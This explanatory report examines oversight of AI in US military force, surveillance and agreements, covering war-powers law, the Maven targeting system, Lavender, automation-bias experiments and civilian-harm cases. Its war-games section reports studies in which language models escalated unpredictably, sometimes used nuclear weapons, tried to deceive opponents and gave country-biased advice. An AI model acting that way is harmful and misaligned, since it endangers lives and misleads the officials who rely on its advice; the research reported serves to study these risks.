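# Oversight of AI in Decisions on Military Force, Surveillance and International Agreements

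## Who decides on force, surveillance and international agreements, and where does AI come in?

Democratic constitutions rarely let one person alone decide to use military force, conduct secret surveillance or make international agreements. A legislature authorizes and funds the action, an executive carries it out, and courts or committees check the result. Governments now use artificial intelligence in this work. Software picks out possible targets in drone video, searches intelligence data for people and patterns, and proposes courses of action to commanders and officials. Such an output is called an algorithmic recommendation, and a person should weigh it before deciding.

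The United States has the fullest public record. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run military operations, use a platform called Maven Smart System. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that this was ten times as many as they could have struck before they had the system.

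An oversight threshold is the point at which a use of AI triggers a duty to obtain approval, notify someone, keep a record or submit to review. No constitution appears to set such a threshold. Existing thresholds cover acts such as declaring war or making a treaty, and it is unsettled how they apply when software has influenced the act.

### The constitutional division of powers

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and fund the armed forces, and to make rules for them. Article II makes the president commander in chief and largely responsible for diplomacy. The official commentary, Constitution Annotated's *Article II Executive Branch* (2022), lists military command among the president's exclusive powers and treaty-making among the shared powers. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. No comparable clause assigns power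 over surveillance. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and statutes supply most of the other rules.

The line between regulating the forces and commanding them remains unclear. Justice Robert Jackson, whose 1952 opinion is the usual starting point, accepted that Congress cannot take command away from the president, but noted that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command." He thought Congress's rules for the forces might extend some way into command itself. Chief Justice Salmon Chase had drawn the line differently in an 1866 opinion, writing that Congress may legislate for war but may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." Supporters of a law requiring a person to check every target that software nominates could call it a rule for the forces, while a president could call it interference in a campaign.

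Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over such disputes, either because the question is political or because the plaintiffs have no right to sue, according to *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. When President Carter withdrew from a defense treaty with Taiwan, for instance, 25 members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding who holds the power to end a treaty.

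### Jackson's three categories

When courts do reach the substance, they use a framework from the steel seizure case. During the Korean War a strike threatened US steel production, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run the mills. The Supreme Court struck down the order by six votes to three, as the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* recounts. Concurring, Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, argued that a president's power rises and falls with the position that Congress has taken. He described three situations:

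1. **Congress has authorized the act**, openly or by implication. The president adds Congress's power to the powers of the office, and courts strongly presume the act lawful.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president can rely only on the powers of the office, in a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority or where nobody is sure who holds it.
3. **Congress has forbidden the act**, openly or by implication. Presidential power is then "at its lowest ebb," and the act survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach altogether.

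Jackson treated the steel seizure as forbidden because Congress had already provided other ways to obtain supplies or deal with such a crisis, and Truman had used none of them.

Two later cases matter for AI. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court described the categories as points along a spectrum and treated years of congressional silence as a sign of consent. The Congressional Research Service infers that Congress has to restrict a foreign policy action quite specifically before a court will treat it as forbidden. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court upheld a president's refusal to follow a foreign policy statute, apparently the only time it has done so, on the narrow subject of recognizing foreign states.

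Inaction by Congress therefore has legal effects. Where no statute addresses a military use of AI, the president acts under some broader authorization or in the zone of twilight, and each year of unopposed use may strengthen the president's legal claim to continue. A specific prohibition would leave the president's authority for that use at its weakest, though a vaguely worded one might not.

### Agreements and directives

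An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without the two-thirds Senate consent that a treaty requires. It binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does. A 2020 study cited by the Congressional Research Service put executive agreements at well over 90 percent of US international agreements since the late 1930s. Some rest on statutes and some on the president's own powers. Governments also sign non-binding instruments, which are written understandings that they do not intend to create legal obligations. One example is the 2023 US political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

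An operational directive is an order or standing instruction from a president, minister or commander that governs how the country's own forces or agencies use force or conduct surveillance. It makes no commitment to another government and needs no Senate vote, but it must stay within the law. The Supreme Court enforced that limit as early as 1804. Congress had authorized the capture of ships sailing to French ports, but the president's directive also covered ships sailing from them, and the Court held that part of the directive invalid.

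AI's influence is harder to oversee in directives than in international agreements because the results are less visible. If software shapes a negotiating position, the executive must normally report the resulting text to Congress. A directive shaped by software may be a classified order that few people outside the chain of command ever read.

### From data to order

The US process for planning an air strike shows where recommendations enter. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the process, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database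 into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for units.

Maven puts much of this on one screen. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, trained to recognize objects in images, draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. An analyst checks the label. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect on the same system.

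Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are layered on top of these functions to answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Public accounts leave some doubt about how much they contribute to the choice of targets. Defense One describes Claude, Anthropic's model, as an interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) relays reports that the Pentagon's AI generated hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, ranked them and evaluated their legality. Both accounts can be true, since Maven combines many models and the Brennan Center is describing AI use as a whole.

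Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One. But by the time a commander chooses, AI outputs have already influenced which objects an analyst examined, which of those reached the target list and which weapons were listed with them. Fewer people are now involved in the process, too. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but the figures it gives cover targets and staff, not mistakes.

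According to the Brennan Center, AI used for surveillance can combine location records, social media posts and purchased commercial data to reconstruct a person's movements, associations and habits. An analyst reads the result, and an official decides whether to look further, pass the information on or act against the person.

The decision to go to war is a harder case because there is less to observe. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, identify two ways AI could contribute to it. An automated defense could start a conflict by itself, for example by responding to a cyberattack, or a system could give predictions and recommendations to leaders who make the final decision. Erskine and Miller regard such direct contributions as imminent. AI already contributes indirectly through its use in collecting and analyzing intelligence.

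### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it gives people analysis or recommendations but does not carry out the action itself. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), also depends on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. A guided missile that homes in on a target chosen by a person is therefore only semi-autonomous.

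In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two types of system across four phases of targeting: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the damage. Autonomous weapons operate only while forces carry out the mission. Forces can use decision support systems in every phase, although their use in setting goals is probably still more aspiration than practice.

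If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. That person may not catch the mistake, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A human judgment requirement is meant to address this risk. It is a rule that a person must be able to exercise judgment over a use of force, not merely approve it.

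Some systems move between the two classes. The US Patriot air-defense missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Patriot's hardware is the same in both modes, so Blanchard and Bruun suggest looking at how forces configure and command a system in a given use.

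The law of armed conflict applies in both cases, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) confirms in ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*. Three of its rules recur in arguments about AI:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
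- Precautions in attack require everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm.

In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC stressed that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgment whatever tools they used.

### Four duties, and mistakes that nobody can undo

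An oversight threshold can trigger four duties, and US law already has examples of each. Approval means that someone must agree before the act, as the Senate does with treaties and as a special court does when the government wants to monitor an individual for foreign intelligence. Notice means telling someone, who may have no power to stop the act. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, as amended, the secretary of state reports new international agreements to Congress every month, and the War Powers Resolution requires a report within 48 hours of certain military deployments. Record-keeping means preserving what an overseer would need later. For example, a 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to compile annual inventories of their high-impact national security AI. Review means checking a practice against the rules, as the same surveillance court does when it periodically examines the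 ground rules for a program that needs no individual orders.

Applying these duties to AI is not simple. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, points out that notification laws assume a discrete set of identifiable actions, whereas a battlefield command system may run continuously. Someone must first decide which of its outputs count as events worth reporting.

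The timing of oversight matters most when a mistake is permanent, because a later inquiry cannot reverse it. In the 2026 war, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighboring military base and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let targeting move faster than people could verify it. That is plausible, but the findings it reports establish only that the data was out of date, not that an algorithm nominated the school or that a slower process would have caught the error.

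Disclosing data is also irreversible. According to CSIS, Maven includes a feature that automatically sends releasable intelligence to partner networks, and once another government has copied a file, the sender cannot recall it. Private information exposed by a leak also cannot be recovered. By contrast, a country can often withdraw from an international agreement under its terms, though perhaps not before a partner has relied on it. Approval beforehand is therefore more important for a strike or a disclosure than for most agreements, and a report to Congress 48 hours later is less useful for them.

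### The double black box

Secrecy complicates all four duties. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who favors a new statute for high-risk uses, describes two black boxes. The first is classification, which already hides national security decisions from most outsiders. The second is the AI model used in those decisions, because even its users generally cannot see how it reached a recommendation. As a result, overseers struggle to learn what the government decided, and the officials they question may be unable to explain why.

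The effect reaches the government's own lawyers. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, notes that they may be unable to trace the data on which a contractor trained its model, and so unable to tell whether it was collected without a legally required warrant. Congress is further removed, since it depends on the executive for information. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, as Deeks observed in a lecture summarized in Handrinos (2026), *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, and a person who never learns that an algorithm singled them out is unlikely to bring one.

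## How often do AI recommendations go wrong, and do human reviewers notice?

No government appears to publish how often its military AI gives wrong recommendations or how often people catch them. The public evidence consists of a few early test results, reconstructions of particular strikes by journalists and monitoring groups, and experiments on volunteers and commercial language models. None of it measures either rate for a current system in combat.

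A strike that involves AI can go wrong in several ways. The system may produce a wrong output, such as labeling a school as a barracks. A reviewer may accept that output despite having the time and information to reject it. Or the work may move too fast for even a careful reviewer to check it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) likewise treats accuracy, overreliance and tempo as separate risks. They need different remedies. Better testing reduces the number of wrong outputs but doesn't stop reviewers from approving outputs without checking them, and training reviewers helps little if targets arrive faster than anyone can examine them.

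### Maven's test results

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. The first algorithm went to the Middle East that December. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps later developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises with technology companies.

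Just Security reports that in early tests the system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that monitors civilian harm, puts accuracy below 30 percent in deserts such as western Iraq's, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. Dense foliage and decoys also cause problems. These figures describe early versions, and no accuracy figures for the 2026 system appear to be public.

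Accuracy drops in snow because a machine-learning model performs well on images that resemble its training data but can fail without warning on others. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly on pictures of Russia or Germany. The model's confidence score may still be high, so the analyst sees nothing unusual on the screen. Good test results in one region are therefore weak evidence that a model will work in another.

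A single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the system makes. Missing a tank and mistaking a farm truck for a tank both lower the score, but only the second mistake directly endangers civilians. When targets are rare, a larger share of alerts are false. Suppose software scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and correctly classifies 95 percent of the launchers and 95 percent of the other vehicles. It will flag 95 launchers and 495 harmless vehicles, so about five of every six alerts will be false. The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something uncommon, which is why so much depends on the person who reads the alerts.

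### Three cases from Syria, Iraq and Somalia

In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. According to Barakat, the survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm laborers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

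If Barakat's account is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of Maven's accuracy would have counted the detection as a success. The mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, since object detection cannot establish whether a vehicle is one.

In the second case, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used at any point in the targeting,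 then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The two answers cannot both be fully reliable, and the second suggests that the military kept no record of which software was used in each strike.

Maven's algorithms arrived at a US base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, and its minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays these figures from Shabibi's investigation. Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, and the share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

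The increase does not show that Maven caused the harm, because more strikes under looser rules could produce the same figures without any AI. Shortly before the algorithms arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified, so nobody outside the government can compare those strikes with the rest. The data does undercut the claim that Maven visibly made strikes safer for civilians, at least in Somalia in those years.

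### The Iran campaign and the Maduro raid

Defense One and CSIS reported more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that also describes the war's pace. Stanley credited Grok, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with enabling US forces, through Maven, to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours."

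Stanley made that statement in a lawsuit that the civil rights organization NAACP had brought against xAI over unpermitted gas turbines at a Mississippi power plant. The government wanted the case dismissed, and his declaration was meant to show that Grok was too important to lose, so he had reason to stress its contribution. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) notes that he did not describe how operators used Grok in combat. He did say that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words, on the top-secret network each day. Other reports credit Anthropic's Claude with a role in Maven during the same campaign, and the public record does not separate the two models' contributions.

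Even less is known about AI's role in the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation, but public accounts do not establish whether it summarized intelligence, helped plan the raid or did something else. The report is evidence that the military has adopted Claude, but it can't be used to judge how well Claude performed.

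Officials have described speed as the main benefit. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. Neither his figure nor the figures from Iran include the number of recommendations that people rejected. Rejecting a third of them would suggest that reviewers were checking the recommendations, but rejecting almost none could mean either that the system was very good or that the review was very thin. The number of strikes can't be used to distinguish between those two explanations.

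The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who might have slowed a doubtful strike. A program begun in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analyzing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, which is plausible but impossible to test. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. More targets and fewer specialists would strain the review even if every algorithm worked as designed.

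### The school in Minab

Critics most often cite the strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. According to preliminary findings, the cause was out-of-date intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reporting, which Just Security summarizes, indicates that commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision.

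No official account has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. If Bloomberg's report is correct, Maven produced a wrong recommendation, though perhaps only because someone had given it a wrong record. An algorithm that reads an entry wrongly marked "military" will pass the mistake on, and a human planner might have done the same. If the report about the warnings is also correct, the commanders had information that should have stopped the strike. That would suggest that review failed, possibly because of the pace, since people rushing through a long list are more likely to override a warning. Both reports could be true, and neither rules out the other failures.

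The Pentagon's full investigation could settle much of this. It began in March 2026 and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released them since. The death toll is also unsettled, since a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and earlier reports gave 175.

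Central Command responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The added AI could be useful, because software that compares old and new satellite images could detect a fence built between a base and a school. But it would help only if someone had to act on the alert, and commanders in this case reportedly already had warnings.

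### Lavender

The only widely reported error rate for an AI system that nominates people as targets comes from Israel's use of AI in Gaza. For *'Lavender'* (2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the system of that name. They said that it rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be connected to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

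The officers said that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time, after which the army approved wide use of the list. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not strike everyone it had marked, so this is not an estimate of deaths. According to the officers, some of the people wrongly listed were police or civil defense workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, or people who had acquired a phone that a militant once used.

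One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He felt he added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval," a phrase Airwars also quotes. Several officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. That check would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but it would miss every man it had wrongly marked. Even with more time, a reviewer who checked only the target's sex would have missed most errors.

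The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules.

Part of this disagreement may be about words, because a database that ranks people by likely affiliation could fit both descriptions. The dispute over review is more substantial, though both accounts could be accurate, since the officers described what they did and the army described what its rules required. The officers are anonymous, and neither the sample behind the 90 percent figure nor any log of review times is public, so the error rate is best treated as a serious allegation by people with direct knowledge, not as a measurement.

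### Experiments on human reviewers

Unlike investigators of real strikes, experimenters know the right answer and can see whether a person abandons it after seeing a machine's advice.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest such study on a national security task and published it as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries and set their hypotheses in advance. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw advice labeled as coming from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

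People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves and the described competence of the adviser also affected the results. This is a concern for a military that is giving AI tools to large numbers of new users, because a short introductory course might move people from distrust to too much trust. The study did not test that directly, and its participants were members of the public who made no decisions on which lives depended.

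*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments in which a total of several hundred participants played drone operators. They had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to fire. After each initial choice, a robot randomly agreed or disagreed with them. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which substantially reduced their accuracy.

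The experiment shows how readily people defer when they are unsure, but not how often soldiers would defer to Maven. The images were deliberately hard to remember, so it was reasonable to accept a second opinion, and the participants had no professional training in the task. They also had little chance to learn that this adviser was useless, whereas an analyst who works with a system for months may discover where it fails.

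Erskine and Miller argue that fluent language models worsen automation bias because users credit them with understanding and reflection that the models lack. In their experiments, Holbrook and colleagues found that people trusted a robot in the room no more than one on a screen, and trusted the most humanlike virtual robot only modestly more than the least humanlike. That modest difference gives the claim some support, but most of the deference occurred even without a humanlike appearance. The robots were not chatbots that could argue for their advice, so the effect of persuasive language remains an open question.

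Two military accidents suggest that operators can err both by accepting a system's wrong output and by misreading its correct output. In 2003, Patriot missile crews in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the system classified the friendly aircraft as missiles, killing three airmen. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members under pressure reported that it was descending toward them. Training operators only to doubt the system would address the first kind of error but might make the second more likely.

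None of these experiments reproduced the third failure, a workload too heavy to allow any real checking. Participants judged a limited number of cases in one sitting, rather than reviewing targets hour after hour at the rate reported from Iran. The effect of that rate on trained staff is probably the most important missing result.

### Language models in war games

Experiments on decisions about war itself usually test a language model without a human reviewer. Researchers give the model a fictional crisis and record what it chooses or recommends.

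*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight fictional countries over 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most extreme behavior came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a government would be unlikely to choose as an adviser.

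That study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been calmer. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. People and models broadly agreed on the overall course but differed on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on which model was used and whether it simulated a discussion among the players before deciding. A commander who received one such recommendation could not know that a different setup would have produced another.

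In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios and varied which country the model was advising. Some models, including Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. All seven treated countries differently to some degree, and often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. This kind of bias is harder for reviewers to catch than a mislabeled tank, because each answer may look reasonable alone and the pattern appears only across hundreds of answers.

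In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose to give in, even when it was losing. The models also tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about their opponents' intentions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is a reason to test AI advisers under the time limits of a real crisis.

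There are good reasons not to read these games as forecasts. The models had no indication that real people would be harmed, and a game built around a ladder of nuclear options encourages players to escalate. Payne's study had no human control group. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and the military may configure its own versions differently. Also, unlike mislabeling a school, escalating is not always an error, because a firm response may prevent a war.

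In games from 2024 to 2026 that used different models and designs, the AI's advice changed with the choice of model, the framing of the question, the country or the deadline. These findings of instability have held up best. No person received the advice, so the games don't show whether a president or general would follow it, which is the decision automation bias would affect.

### Where people and machines do better together

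The case for AI in these decisions is that people also make terrible mistakes, and make more of them when they are tired or short of information. In the Baghdadi raid, the algorithm detected something that people had missed. The same ability could save lives if it were used to look for civilians instead of vehicles to attack.

ARI wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, but it calls Maven the clearest available example of automation that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors in a supporting role. It gives no measurements to support this, and the study it cites on Maven's benefits dates from 2016, a year before the project began. The software did worse than analysts in the early tank tests, but those tests did not measure analysts using the software, which is how Maven works in practice.

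Research in other fields gives a better idea of what a human reviewer and an AI might achieve together. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. These losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people.

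This finding suggests that analysts who identified 84 percent of tanks had a good chance of doing better when teamed with software that identified 60 percent. If newer software identifies tanks better than analysts do, the analysts' corrections could make its results worse. Reviewers would still be useful, because deciding whether an attack is lawful or wise requires more than identifying an object. But they should then spend their time on questions the software cannot answer, such as who is in the vehicle and whether the record is current.

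Medicine has strong evidence that AI can help human reviewers. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI helped the radiologists. Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms, and radiologists had 44 percent fewer scans to read. Doctors could confirm the results with biopsies, but a military targeting team rarely gets such confirmation, particularly if nobody investigates the site after a strike.

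The nearest military equivalent is Raven Sentry, a warning system that US forces in Afghanistan used to predict insurgent attacks. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel, reported in *Raven Sentry* (2024) that by October 2020 the system was about 70 percent accurate, similar to human analysts, and much faster. Forces could check its predictions against what happened. They used the predictions to prepare for attacks, not to select people to kill, so a false alarm did far less harm than a wrongly chosen target would.

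Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection center, lists uses of AI aimed directly at reducing harm. AI could keep no-strike lists current, estimate how the loss of a power station would affect hospitals, and speed up investigations after a strike. The author considers these uses technically feasible but found no Pentagon program dedicated to them. The checks that Central Command added after Minab may be a start. They give reason to expect that AI can reduce harm, but no published results yet show that it has.

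### What outsiders cannot measure

Outside researchers cannot calculate an error rate for any major military AI system, because neither the number of recommendations it made nor the number that were wrong is public. Survivors and reporters sometimes reveal strikes that kill civilians, but correct recommendations, and wrong ones that a reviewer stopped, do not become public. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the known disasters whether AI makes mistakes more or less often than the planners it replaced.

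The reviewers' performance is just as hidden. To assess it, researchers would need to know what share of recommendations people rejected, how long they spent on each and what information they had. They would also need to know what happened when a reviewer raised a doubt, which is the question in dispute in the Minab case. An army could release such figures in aggregate, months later, without naming a target or a source.

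Secrecy may not be the only obstacle, as the al-Rawi case suggests that the military itself sometimes cannot reconstruct what role the software played. Airwars has examined hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessors did not investigate the technology behind the choice of target. But labeling is possible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If that label stayed attached as the intelligence moved into a target file and then into a strike order, investigators could at least tell which strikes to compare.

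## When does force guided by AI need approval from Congress?

No US statute requires Congress to approve a military operation just because AI helped plan or carry it out. The need for approval depends on the size and kind of operation, and on whether US forces have entered "hostilities," a term Congress left undefined. Executive branch lawyers consider the danger to US personnel when answering both questions. Unmanned systems reduce that danger, so an operation that relies on them is easier to present as one the president can order alone.

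### The president's test for acting alone

The executive's test for using force without approval from Congress comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (2023), the Justice Department unit whose legal advice binds the executive branch. The office set out the test in a 2018 opinion on missile strikes in Syria, which it sent to the American Civil Liberties Union in 2023. The president must reasonably determine that the operation serves important national interests, and the operation's "anticipated nature, scope and duration" must fall short of a war in the constitutional sense, which only Congress can declare.

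The national interest condition excludes very little. The office has accepted protecting Americans and their property, helping allies, supporting the United Nations, keeping a region stable and relieving humanitarian disasters. It does not judge how important any of these interests is, because it regards that as a question of policy.

The condition about war is narrower, at least as written. The office reserves the term for "prolonged and substantial military engagements" that typically expose US personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. It used that standard in the Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) to approve an air campaign without a vote in Congress. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* traces the test to a 1994 opinion on Haiti. The article also lists the factors that government lawyers usually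 weigh: whether the plan involves ground troops or only air strikes, whether the opponent is a state, how many casualties are likely, whether the fighting could escalate and how long it might last.

The 2018 strikes passed the test easily because the United States only fired missiles from ships, 105 of them at three chemical weapons sites, and all landed within a few minutes of each other. The January 2026 raid on Venezuela was a much harder case because it combined bombing with ground troops, and planners expected as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the route. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the Justice Department released the office's memo on the raid in redacted form that month. In the memo, the office still concluded that the raid would not be a war. It thought that even losing the whole strike force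 would probably not produce casualties on the scale of a war, and it compared the raid with the Vietnam War, which had 40,934 US casualties.

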